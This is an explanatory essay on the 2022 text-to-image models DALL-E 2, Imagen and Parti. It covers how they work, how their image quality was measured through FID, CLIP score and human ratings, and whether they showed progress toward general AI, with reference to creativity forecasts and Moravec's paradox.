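# Text-to-image models of 2022 as evidence about the pace toward general AI

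## The 2022 claim that image generators pointed toward general AI

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Between April and June 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and Google announced Imagen and Parti. The quality of the pictures surprised many observers. People at OpenAI described DALL-E 2 as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can. Critics responded with prompts that the models got wrong, such as a horse riding an astronaut. The argument that followed mixed judgments about the pictures with forecasts about the future of AI, which require different evidence.

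### What a text-to-image model does

A prompt can be as short as "an apple" or describe a whole scene. One example in Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* is a sloth holding a small treasure chest with a golden glow coming out of it. The model learns to match words and pictures from a large collection of captioned images. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) used about 860 million image-caption pairs to train Imagen.

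A prompt never specifies every detail of a picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) gives the example of a painting of a capybara in a field at sunrise. The picture may need a shadow, depending on which way the animal stands, even though the caption doesn't mention one. The model has to fill in such details and can do so differently each time, so one prompt yields many pictures. DALL-E 2 initially returned ten in about 15 seconds, according to Platformer's mid-2022 newsletter piece *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. Anyone judging the model therefore has to decide whether one correct picture in ten counts as a success.

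### From DALL-E to Parti

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, a version of its language model GPT-3 that produced images from captions. The images were 256 pixels square, and Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, recalled them as cartoonish, often against a plain background. In December 2021, OpenAI turned to diffusion, a method that makes an image by removing noise step by step, with *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021).

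OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and a week later posted the technical paper, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues' *Hierarchical text-conditional image generation with CLIP latents* (2022). Four of its five authors came from the GLIDE team. DALL-E 2's images were 1,024 pixels square and could pass for photographs. Google published Imagen, another diffusion model, in May. Parti, which followed in June, instead predicted codes for patches of the image one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, from other developers, also arrived in 2022. That October, the machine-learning researcher Irpan wrote that similar systems often appear close together because people working on the same problem tend to find the same good ideas within a few months of each other.

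### Who could use them

For much of this period, outsiders knew the models mainly from pictures that the developers chose to publish. For the first DALL-E, OpenAI published a gallery. It generated 512 images for each caption and showed the 32 ranked highest by CLIP, another of its models, which scores how well an image fits a caption. Nichol and colleagues released a version of GLIDE, but it was a smaller model trained on filtered data, because they thought the full one would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce.

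OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in stages. The preview began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). On 18 May the company began admitting up to 1,000 more people a week (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). A few weeks later, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Platformer that the number of users was in the low thousands. On 20 July the company began inviting a million people from its waitlist and selling image credits (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). By September it had dropped the waitlist, and more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day.

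Google kept both of its models closed. Saharia and colleagues released neither code nor a public demo of Imagen, citing the risk of misuse, pornographic and racist material in one of the training datasets, and social biases in the output, including a tendency to draw people with lighter skin. Google Research withheld Parti's models, code and data pending "further safeguards", but published more than 1,600 test prompts that anyone could try on another model.

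These conditions limited what a reader could infer from a published picture. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) openly describes how Parti's showpiece images were produced. Someone tried a prompt, looked at the results and reworded it repeatedly, sometimes to push the model further and sometimes to work around a failure, until it gave images worth picking. The paper calls this "growing the cherry tree" and also includes a page of failures. The Imagen team used random samples in its experiments but selected the pictures at the front of its paper. A hand-picked picture shows that a model can produce such an image, but not how often it does.

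Critics had better access to DALL-E 2 than to Imagen. For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), Marcus, Davis and Aaronson could choose their own prompts because one of them had access to the system. They could also report every image it returned, except where OpenAI's rules on pictures of recognizable people prevented it. When Gary Marcus wrote about Imagen in *Horse rides astronaut*, he had only the Imagen paper and whatever people with access had posted online, and he conceded that this was not a proper experiment and that his analysis could be wrong. A laboratory at Berkeley tried one of its own prompts on Imagen by asking a member of Google's team to run it.

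### What OpenAI's people claimed

The best-known statement came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By Marcus's account, he wrote "AGI is gonna be wild" on Twitter 45 minutes after announcing DALL-E 2. The tweet contains no date or argument, and only its timing links it to DALL-E 2.

Altman's *DALL•E 2*, a longer blog post from the same day, did not mention AGI. He expected computers to take more of their instructions in ordinary language, up to an "AI office worker" that handles requests as a person would. He thought the model seemed to "understand" (his quotation marks) concepts and how they relate. He also took DALL-E 2 as a reminder that AI is very hard to predict, since people had long expected creative work to be the last kind that machines would do.

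Prafulla Dhariwal, who worked on both GLIDE and DALL-E 2, was more explicit. "Our aim is to create general intelligence," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in remarks that Marcus reprinted. He called models that connect vision and language "a crucial step" in teaching machines to perceive the world as people do, and eventually in developing AGI. In its headline, the magazine presented DALL-E 2's image of an astronaut on horseback as a milestone in AI's progress toward making sense of the world.

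Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn in an interview that DALL-E 2 was an important step toward general AI. He said general AI would need "multimodal" understanding, the ability to connect words with the images they apply to and images with the words that apply to them, and that DALL-E 2 was an attempt to build an AI with that ability.

If general AI needs a link between words and images, a system with that link is closer to general AI than one without it, but this argument doesn't establish how many steps remain or how long each will take. It also doesn't depend much on how good the pictures are. Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) had already described the first DALL-E, whose pictures were cartoonish, as one of the latest steps toward systems with "elements of general intelligence". OpenAI existed to build AGI, so its staff could be expected to describe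 a successful project as progress toward it. Their statements are good evidence of the company's aims but weaker evidence of how far it had got.

Saharia and colleagues at Google said their main aim was to advance research on generative methods, using text-to-image synthesis as a test bed, but they also credited Imagen with "a deep level of language understanding". Critics later attacked that phrase specifically.

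It was mostly observers who took image generators as evidence of when AGI would arrive. Marcus could see why someone who watched each system outdo the last might conclude that AGI was imminent, and he accused the big technology companies of wanting people to think so. Others drew a milder conclusion. *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (The New York Times, 2022) described DALL-E 2 as one of several examples of rapid improvement and noted that the original DALL-E was only a year old.

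### General AI, transformative AI and timeline forecasts

How far away general AI looks depends on how it is defined. Kahn, reporting Sutskever's views, defined it as a single piece of software that performs at human level or better across a wide range of disparate tasks. If it is defined more loosely as AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, several systems working together might qualify. For Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, a truly general-purpose AI would also need common sense, comprehension and reliability, so a system that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably would fall short.

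The related term "transformative AI" avoids some of these disputes because it is defined by AI's effects, whatever abilities produce them. It means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A collection of narrower systems could in principle be transformative, and a general system could change little for some time, for instance if it were too expensive to run widely.

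A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date by which general or transformative AI will exist. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2022 might have given general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If DALL-E 2 led that person to raise the first figure to 15%, the forecast changed, even though the person still thought arrival by 2030 unlikely. Someone can call an image generator "a step toward AGI" without saying whether forecasts should change, or by how much.

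### The doubt in April 2022

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson published their reply within weeks of the announcement. They gave DALL-E 2 fourteen prompts, deliberately harder than the ones then circulating online, and looked at ten images for each. At least one image was fully right for five of the prompts, but all ten were never right for any prompt. They left open which result matters more, writing that a graphic artist choosing among candidates can judge the system by its best image, but that AI for safety-critical uses has to meet a much higher standard.

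After quoting Altman's tweet, Marcus and colleagues called it "reasonable to question" whether DALL-E 2 was progress on the deep problems that stand between current systems and general-purpose AI. They disputed Sutskever's step from linking words with images to understanding them. They did not deny that general AI might come soon by some other route, and fourteen prompts chosen to find weaknesses could not have ruled that out.

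The two camps disagreed less about whether the weakness existed than about what it implied. OpenAI had reported in 2021 that the first DALL-E tended to mix up which color belonged to which object as the number of objects grew. The *Fortune* article in which Sutskever called DALL-E 2 an important step also reported that the model sometimes put the red cube underneath when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one.

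### Three questions in one debate

Much of the disagreement came from treating three questions as one: how good the pictures are, whether the model understands the prompt, and what either implies about when general AI will arrive.

There was little dispute about the visual quality of the pictures. Marcus and colleagues called it "stunning" and praised the model's command of artistic styles.

Understanding is separate from image quality, because a model could draw a superb horse and a superb astronaut and still show the wrong one riding. Altman used the word "understanding" with some hedging, and the Imagen team used it without any. Marcus thought that Imagen almost certainly lacked a deep understanding of language, by which he meant working out what a whole sentence means from its words and grammar. He suspected that the model did something closer to keyword matching instead. He distinguished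 this from whether a skilled user can get the right picture out of the system. A Google scientist had got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by rewording the request. That may be good enough for an artist, but Marcus counted it against the model because the plain wording had failed.

Answering either of the other questions does not settle when general AI will arrive. A model might understand every prompt and still be unable to plan, run an experiment or do most of the other things people do. A model that puts cubes in the wrong order might still be a sign of fast progress if the method behind it also works on other problems. Irpan made this kind of argument in October 2022, saying that nothing about diffusion is specific to images, that researchers were already using it for audio and video, and that at least two years of obvious improvements were still ahead. But Irpan also doubted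 that many other fields had billions of examples that people had put online for free, as images did.

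## How DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti worked and how good their images were

The three systems differed in how they turned a prompt into numbers and how they turned those numbers into a picture. The prompt "A photo of an astronaut riding a horse," which Saharia and colleagues used to compare settings of Imagen, is enough to show the differences.

### Drawing by removing noise

Developers train a diffusion model such as DALL-E 2 or Imagen by adding random noise to captioned images and having a neural network estimate the originals. They do this with millions of images and at every noise level, from slight grain to pure static. To draw a new picture, the network starts from static and estimates the clean image behind it. A sampling procedure moves the static slightly toward that estimate, and the network runs again on the result. DALL-E 2's main image model took 250 such steps per picture.

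In the notation of Saharia and colleagues, slightly simplified, x is the original image, c is the caption in numerical form and ε is the noise. The noise level t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The noisy image is x_t = α_t·x + σ_t·ε, where α_t shrinks and σ_t grows as t rises. Training adjusts the network, x̂, to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

w_t · ‖x̂(x_t, c) − x‖²

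This is the squared difference between the estimated pixels and the original ones, averaged over images, noise samples and noise levels. The factor w_t gives some noise levels more weight than others. The formula has no term for whether the picture matches the caption. The network learns to use the caption only because it helps estimate the pixels. For example, when noise hides most of a photo, knowing that it shows a horse narrows down what a brown patch is likely to be.

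On its own, this gives the caption too little influence, so all three systems added a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers blank out the caption for some of the examples (10% of them in Imagen's case), and the same network learns to work both with and without one. When drawing, the network makes both estimates of the noise at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

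ε̃ = s·ε(x_t, c) + (1 − s)·ε(x_t)

Here ε(x_t, c) is the noise estimate with the caption, ε(x_t) is the estimate without it, and s is the guidance weight. At s = 1 the formula returns the captioned estimate. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.30 with the caption and 0.20 without it, a weight of 3 triples the 0.10 difference and gives 0.50, well past the captioned estimate.

Guidance had a large effect. Nichol and colleagues compared two versions of GLIDE, OpenAI's model from December 2021, one with 300 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) and one with 3.5 billion. The ratings imply that the smaller version with guidance would beat the larger one without it in about 57% of direct comparisons on photorealism and 64% on how well the image matched the caption. Some of the visible progress of this period therefore came from a better way of sampling, which doubles the work at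 each step but doesn't need a larger model.

Raising the guidance weight makes the images for a prompt more alike, and high weights make their colors garish. Saharia and colleagues traced the garish colors to pixel estimates that fell outside the range found in real images. These errors build up because the model runs repeatedly on its own output. Their remedy, dynamic thresholding, clips the most extreme pixel values at each step and rescales the rest to fit the normal range. This let Imagen use much higher guidance weights than earlier systems.

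### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 depends on CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of an image and its caption to point in similar directions, and those of mismatched pairs to point in different directions.

Ramesh and colleagues built the rest of the system around these embeddings. CLIP's text encoder first turns the astronaut prompt into a text embedding. A second model, the prior, uses the caption and the text embedding to generate an image embedding, the 1,024 numbers that CLIP might assign to a suitable picture. The prior is a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model that removes noise from embeddings rather than pixels. It generates two candidate embeddings and keeps the one closer to the text embedding.

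A decoder with 3.5 billion parameters, adapted from GLIDE, then generates an image 64 pixels square that fits the summary. Two more diffusion models, called upsamplers, enlarge it to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels square. They have 700 million and 300 million parameters and never receive the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that it didn't help. The 64-pixel image therefore determines how the subjects relate, such as who is riding whom.

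The paper expresses the two main stages as a product of probabilities:

P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) · P(z|y)

Here y is the caption, x is the image and z is the image's CLIP embedding. The prior gives P(z|y), the probability of an embedding given the caption, and the decoder gives P(x|z, y), the probability of an image given the embedding and the caption. Because CLIP assigns each image exactly one embedding, the probability of the image given the caption equals the probability of the image and its embedding together. By the chain rule, this is the product of the two factors, with no need to sum over other possible embeddings. To generate an image, the system draws an embedding from the prior and then an image from the decoder.

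Ramesh and colleagues used small models to test whether the prior was needed, since CLIP's text embedding already describes the prompt. Feeding text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings gave clearly worse pictures by an automatic measure. A decoder trained on text embeddings came much closer to the full design, which raters preferred only 57% of the time for photorealism and 53% for caption match, plus or minus about 3 points.

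The clearer benefit was variety. In one demonstration, Ramesh and colleagues raised the guidance weight for a prompt about a green vase of red roses. GLIDE's pictures converged on the same camera angle, color and size, but DALL-E 2's did not, because the embedding had already fixed the content of each scene before guidance acted on the decoder. The design's weakness is that an embedding can omit details in the prompt, such as which color belongs to which object. Ramesh and colleagues also gave the decoder the caption directly, hoping to recover such details, but this helped little.

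The production version of DALL-E 2 differed from the one in the paper. OpenAI modified the architecture, trained the model for longer and used a larger dataset, filtered for safety and for attractive images, so the paper's measurements don't exactly describe the model people used.

### Imagen

Imagen takes its text encoder from T5, a language model that Google had trained on about 800 gigabytes of text and no images. It does not use a CLIP embedding or a prior. The encoder of the largest version, T5-XXL, has 4.6 billion parameters, more than all of Imagen's image models combined. Saharia and colleagues kept the encoder frozen while training the image models, so it represented what the picture should show using only what it had learned from text.

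T5-XXL turns the astronaut prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word, each reflecting the words around it. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters then generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, using a mechanism called cross-attention that lets each region of the image draw on any part of the sequence. When Saharia and colleagues compressed the sequence into a single vector, image quality and the match with the prompt both got noticeably worse. Imagen thus keeps the words of the prompt separate while generating the image, whereas DALL-E 2 relies mostly on a single summary of them.

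Two upsamplers, with 600 million and 400 million parameters, enlarge Imagen's image first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels square. Unlike DALL-E 2's, they also receive the text. During training, the team added varying amounts of noise to the small images and gave the upsamplers the noise level as an input, which trained them to repair flaws as well as enlarge the image.

### Parti

Parti generates images by a kind of translation, from an English prompt into a sequence of codes for image patches. Yu and colleagues first trained an image tokenizer, a network that learns 8,192 codes for small patches and can rebuild a picture from them. It turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, so Parti has to predict 1,024 tokens instead of 196,608 raw color values.

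A Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then learns to produce the tokens from the caption. Its encoder processes the words, and its decoder predicts one image token after another:

P(image|caption) = P(token 1|caption) · P(token 2|token 1, caption) · … 

Parti models the probability of an image as a product of 1,024 terms, one for each token in a grid. Each term is the probability of a token given the caption and the tokens before it. For a prompt about an astronaut, the decoder begins in one corner, perhaps with a patch of sky, and fills the grid row by row. The tokenizer then converts the tokens into pixels, and a small network enlarges the result to 1,024 pixels square.

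In its experiments, the Parti team generated 16 images per prompt and had another model, CoCa, rank them by how well they fit the text. Most of Parti's results therefore describe the image CoCa ranked best out of 16, while Imagen's describe random attempts. For the first DALL-E, OpenAI had generated 512 candidates per caption.

| | DALL-E 2 | Imagen | Parti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the prompt | CLIP embedding, plus the caption | Sequence of T5 embeddings | Sequence from Parti's own text encoder |
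| Method of drawing | Diffusion | Diffusion | Prediction of image tokens |
| Main models (parameters) | Prior 1 billion, decoder 3.5 billion | Text encoder 4.6 billion, image model 2 billion | Transformer 20 billion, including text encoder |
| Enlargement (parameters) | 700 million and 300 million | 600 million and 400 million | About 30 million |

Parti used the same basic method as the first DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter model, but with a better tokenizer and a larger Transformer. Diffusion was therefore not essential to the quality of the 2022 pictures. All three systems were much smaller than the largest language models of the time. Google's PaLM, published in spring 2022, had 540 billion parameters.

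### What FID and CLIP score measured

The number that the papers used most often to compare systems is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, researchers run a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and record the activity of its last pooling layer. They summarize each set by its mean, μ, and its covariance, Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance between the generated set (g) and the real set (r) is

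FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero. The usual test draws 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose captions average about ten words. A typical caption is "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil."

On this test GLIDE had scored 12.24. DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, Imagen 7.27 and Parti 7.23, and none of these models had trained on COCO. The best earlier score from a model trained on COCO was 7.55. Comparisons between papers can be unreliable, since Ramesh and colleagues put the first DALL-E's score at about 28 and Saharia and colleagues put it at 17.89. The gap of 0.04 between Imagen and Parti is not meaningful, particularly since Parti's score came from selected images.

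FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. Shuffling all 30,000 pictures so that none matched its caption would leave the score unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that real photographs picked at random from COCO's training set scored 2.47, far better than any model, even though they were unrelated to the captions.

A good FID also doesn't guarantee that individual images look real. Yu and colleagues built a search system that answered each prompt with the closest image in Parti's training data. Its FID on COCO was 17.97, much worse than Parti's 7.23, yet raters who compared the two judged the retrieved images more realistic 54.8% of the time. FID penalizes a lack of variety as well as a lack of realism, so repeated images can hurt a search system's score. When the team had the system search COCO's training photos instead, it returned only 17,782 different pictures for 30,000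 prompts.

This also affects the guidance weight. Nichol and colleagues got GLIDE's best FID at a weight of 1.5 but used a weight of 3 for the images they showed to raters, who strongly preferred guided images to unguided ones. The published FID scores for DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti came from images made with weights between 1.2 and 1.35 in the models that determined the content, so they didn't measure the kind of images that made the systems famous.

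The usual automatic measure of how well an image matched its prompt was the CLIP score, which is high when CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption point in nearly the same direction. The score is limited by CLIP's own abilities, and Saharia and colleagues noted that CLIP is ineffective at counting. A model's score can also rise without its images getting better. When Nichol and colleagues steered GLIDE with CLIP directly, the CLIP score rose much more than it did with classifier-free guidance, but human raters judged by a wide margin that classifier-free guidance produced the better match. The team suspected that the CLIP-steered images contained patterns that raised the score without making them fit the prompt.

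### What human raters measured

Saharia and colleagues asked people to judge the photorealism and alignment of images for 200 randomly chosen COCO captions. For photorealism, raters saw an Imagen picture beside the original photograph and chose the one that looked more real. For alignment, they saw an image with its caption and said whether the caption described it accurately, with "yes" scored as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. The team excluded raters who failed more than a fifth of the control questions.

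Raters chose Imagen's picture over the real photograph 39.5% of the time. Raters who couldn't tell the two apart would have chosen it 50% of the time. Imagen's share rose to 43.9% for captions without people, so it was worse at depicting people. For how well the images matched their captions, Imagen scored 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9, a difference within the margin of error.

Imagen's alignment result is weak evidence that it had solved the problem of following a prompt, because the test was unlikely to reveal failures. COCO's captions describe ordinary scenes in a few words, and a model that draws the right objects in a plausible arrangement will usually satisfy them. Real photographs scored only 91.9, so the test couldn't distinguish a good model from a perfect one. The raters also judged images at 256 pixels square, a size that hides many small flaws.

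Ratings of realism and alignment also affect each other. In comparing GLIDE with the first DALL-E, Nichol and colleagues worried that raters might dislike the older model's pictures because they were blurry, so they blurred GLIDE's images in the same way by passing them through DALL-E's image coder. GLIDE's share of the photorealism votes fell from 87% to 66%. Its share of the votes for matching the caption also fell, from 69% to 61%, although the scenes had hardly changed. Raters apparently judge a sharper picture to be a somewhat better match for its caption.

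### DrawBench and PartiPrompts

Both Google teams thought COCO too easy and compiled harder sets of prompts. Saharia and colleagues' DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories. Eight categories test specific difficulties: colors, counting, positions, unusual interactions between objects (such as "A horse riding an astronaut"), quoted text, long descriptions, rare words and misspellings. The other three contain prompts from the first DALL-E's paper, from the critique of DALL-E 2 by Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, and from Reddit.

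In each trial, a rater saw eight random images from each of two models and said which set looked better and which fit the prompt better, or expressed no preference. Twenty-five raters judged each category, 275 in all. They preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for image quality in all 11 categories and clearly preferred it for fit to the prompt in seven. Imagen's lead was especially large for colors, positions and quoted text. It also led GLIDE on fit to the prompt in eight categories.

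These results rank the models but don't measure how often any of them was right. If one model wrongly puts the horse underneath in all eight pictures and another does so in seven, raters may well prefer the second. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged that DALL-E 2 and Imagen both struggled with the unusual interactions. The categories are also small, averaging about 18 prompts, and the team that built Imagen wrote and ran the test.

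Yu and colleagues' PartiPrompts is about eight times as large as DrawBench. Each prompt is labeled with one of 12 subjects, such as animals, vehicles or world knowledge, and one of 11 types of challenge, such as quantity, perspective or linguistic structure. "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labeled as an animal prompt that tests quantity. About a third of the prompts are basic or contain only simple details, another third specify finer detail or a particular style, and the rest are harder. About 7% come from earlier papers.

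The team used PartiPrompts to compare Parti with the team's own image search system. Five raters judged each pair of images, and the majority decided. Parti won on realism for 63.2% of prompts and on match with the prompt for 75.9%. On COCO, it had won on match for only 55.2% and had lost on realism. Search works fairly well for scenes that people have photographed, such as broccoli in a bowl, but the system could find no matching picture for many PartiPrompts. The result is good evidence that Parti did more than return pictures from its training data, although it doesn't show how often the new combinations were correct in every detail.

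### DALL-E 2 compared with GLIDE

Ramesh and colleagues asked raters to choose between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE on photorealism, caption match and diversity. For the first two, raters compared single images. For diversity, they compared two grids of 16 images for the same caption. The figures below show how often raters chose DALL-E 2, and 50% would be a tie.

| Quality | DALL-E 2 preferred | Margin of error (95%) |
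|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 48.9% | ±3.1 points |
| Match with the caption | 45.3% | ±3.0 points |
| Diversity | 70.5% | ±2.8 points |

DALL-E 2 and GLIDE were about equally photorealistic. DALL-E 2 was slightly but measurably worse at matching the caption, and it produced far more varied pictures. GLIDE could have equaled DALL-E 2 on realism and caption matching at a lower guidance weight, but its pictures would still have been less varied.

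DALL-E 2 was a much smaller step beyond GLIDE than the reaction to it would suggest. Most people had never used the full GLIDE, so they compared DALL-E 2 with the first DALL-E and saw a large improvement. OpenAI reported that evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 to the first DALL-E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for caption match. But Nichol and colleagues had already reported 87% and 69% for GLIDE against the same model, even though they gave the first DALL-E the advantage of having its best images chosen with CLIP. GLIDE had less than a third of the first DALL-E's parameters and took about as much computation to train.

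The two sets of percentages may come from somewhat different procedures, so the small differences between them are not meaningful. Together with the direct comparison, though, they indicate that most of the gain in realism had arrived by December 2021. The improvement seemed sudden in April 2022 largely because the public was seeing it for the first time. The comparison with the first DALL-E covers 15 months, so dating the whole improvement to the four months between GLIDE and DALL-E 2 would greatly overestimate the rate of progress.

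The ratings leave out some of what was new. DALL-E 2's images had four times the width and height of GLIDE's. Variety also matters to a person choosing among ten pictures, and the production model may have been better than the one in the paper. The reaction to the pictures was reasonable, but it was a poor measure of how much the underlying research had advanced since the previous winter.

### What larger models improved

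Saharia and colleagues enlarged two parts of Imagen separately. They paired a small image model with successively larger versions of the T5 text encoder, and they increased the image model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. For each combination they varied the guidance weight and plotted FID against CLIP score. Both changes helped, but enlarging the text encoder helped considerably more. According to the abstract, the paper's key discovery is that a model trained only on text improves pictures, and that a bigger one improves them further.

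The comparison was uneven because the text encoders covered a much wider range of sizes than the image models. The image models differed in size by a factor of about seven, while the T5 family runs from about 60 million parameters to 11 billion, counting both encoder and decoder. The experiment shows that enlarging the text encoder helped more than enlarging the image model among the sizes the team tried, but not that each added parameter always helps more in the text encoder. Enlarging the text encoder also added little computation, because a frozen encoder can process all the captions once, before training starts.

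Saharia and colleagues also compared T5-XXL with CLIP's text encoder. On COCO, with image models of 300 million parameters, the two scored similarly on two automatic measures, FID and CLIP score. Image models of that size did poorly on DrawBench, which has harder prompts, so the team trained new ones with 1 billion parameters for that test. Human raters preferred the T5 version for alignment with the prompt in all 11 categories. The team concluded that language models encode complex prompts better than encoders trained to match images with captions. But CLIP's text encoder was much smaller, so size may explain some of the result. Later models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 typically combine CLIP with T5, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training an image model with limited data.

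Yu and colleagues tested the effect of overall size more cleanly, by training four versions of Parti of different sizes on the same data mixture, with the same tokenizer and ranking model.

| Parameters | FID on COCO |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

Every increase in Parti's size improved its FID, but the last, from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, lowered it by less than one point. On PartiPrompts, raters still preferred the larger model for 56.8% of prompts on realism and 62.7% on match with the prompt, so the extra size helped more with following prompts than with realism.

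The gains were also uneven. The 3-billion and 20-billion-parameter versions matched the prompt about equally well for fruit, vegetables and plants. The larger version had a clear lead on abstract ideas, world knowledge, and prompts that asked for writing or an unusual perspective. For "A blue Porsche 356 parked in front of a yellow brick wall," the 3-billion version drew a clean, convincing car that didn't match any real model, apparently a blend of several two-seaters from the 1960s. Only the largest version drew a Porsche 356. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with signs, where the smaller versions garbled "Very Deep Learning" and the 20-billion version wrote it legibly.

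Parti's results support the claim that a strong language model is the key ingredient less well. Yu and colleagues tried training the text encoder on language before training it on pictures, but this helped only marginally at 3 billion parameters. The encoder also did worse on a standard test of language understanding after the picture training than before it. Imagen's encoder was frozen, so its language ability could not decline in this way, which may be why Google's two teams saw such different benefits from training on text.

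## Skill at creative work and why it surprised people

The text-to-image models of 2022 surprised people partly because many had expected creative work to be among the last things machines would learn. Making good pictures probably doesn't require general intelligence. If it did, these models would be a sign that general AI is near.

### What people had expected

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), one of the best-known forecasts of which jobs computers would take over, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do almost any task given enough data, unless it ran into one of three "bottlenecks": perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in highly creative occupations within the next decade or two.

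Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, Frey and Osborne defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artifacts that are both novel and valuable. They thought novelty was the easy part. A drawing program called AARON had already produced thousands of line drawings, which galleries around the world had shown. They thought value was harder because a programmer would have to state what makes a picture good clearly enough to put it into code, and people disagree about that and change their minds.

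They labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not and used those labels to estimate the probability of automation for the rest. Fine artists and illustrators came out at 4.2%, the same as application developers, while mathematicians were at 4.7% and graphic designers at 8.2%. The forecast therefore didn't single out artists as safer than other highly skilled workers, but it did shape career advice. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Frey wrote that low-skill workers would need to train in tasks requiring creative and social intelligence or subtle perception.

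Image generators avoided the obstacle that Frey and Osborne had identified, because nobody had to define a good picture. The models learned from hundreds of millions of pictures that people had thought worth making or posting, and users judged the results by eye. Frey and Osborne had expected data to replace explicit definitions in most other kinds of work, but not in art. Their forecast was about whole occupations, though, and an illustrator's job includes more than producing pictures.

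Frey and Osborne (2023) returned to the subject a decade later in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*. They acknowledged "meaningful progress" but still treated creativity as a bottleneck. An AI can imitate Shakespeare, they argued, because it can train on his works, but someone who wants to make something genuinely new has to decide what to aim for. They also pointed out that a person still had to write the prompt, choose among the results and edit them. In *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, an announcement of a longer paper by the pair, Frey (2023) reported that language models such as GPT-4 were good at combining existing ideas in new ways but not at conceptual leaps. Frey also warned that creative professionals might face more competition and lower wages.

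The later standard is higher than the earlier one. In 2013 Frey and Osborne described one kind of creativity as combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and said the challenge was to find combinations that "make sense." An astronaut on a horse is such a combination, and DALL-E 2 drew it convincingly. Frey and Osborne may be right about conceptual leaps, but that claim is narrower than their original one.

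Sam Altman changed his mind more openly. In 2014, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he said that no computer system was anywhere near being good at cases requiring "judgment or creativity or empathy." Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, contrasted this with his remark nine years later that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. Altman had already written in his blog post on DALL-E 2 that the conventional wisdom was that AI would affect physical labor first, then cognitive labor, and creative work "maybe someday." He now expected the opposite order. As an example, he compared DALL-E 2, which could produce a complete work, with the coding assistant Copilot, which was still very far from producing a full program.

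Altman's account oversimplifies the old view. Frey and Osborne expected many manual jobs to disappear, but they also listed handling irregular objects among the hardest problems and doubted that engineers would fully solve it within two decades. One image generator showed that AI could do one kind of creative work earlier than expected, but it couldn't establish a new order in which AI would learn to do every kind of work.

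### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec and dating from 1988, is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard to automate, while tasks they find difficult can be easy to automate. Wink (2026), in *Moravec's Paradox*, writes that chess, statistics and mathematics need relatively little computation, while walking or picking up a cup of coffee needs a great deal. The usual explanation is that evolution had millions of years to refine movement, so people don't notice how complicated it is. Wink applies the paradox to a popular 2024 tweet by someone who wanted AI to do the laundry and dishes so that they had time for art and writing, not the other way round.

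Moravec's paradox implied that laundry would be hard to automate, but someone applying it in 1988 could have argued either way about art. Drawing is a recent skill that people have to practice, which suggests that it should be easier for machines, like chess. But a convincing picture also requires visual knowledge of how light falls, how fur looks and how bodies bend, and Moravec counted perception, like movement, among the old skills that are hard for machines.

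Image generation doesn't fit the paradox's claim about computation very well either, since the 2022 models needed substantial computation. By 2022 the data and computing power were available for generating pictures, but there was no comparable supply of recorded examples for doing laundry.

### The argument from creativity

The argument that links image models to general AI is that creative work needs general intelligence and these models do creative work, so general intelligence must be closer than it seemed.

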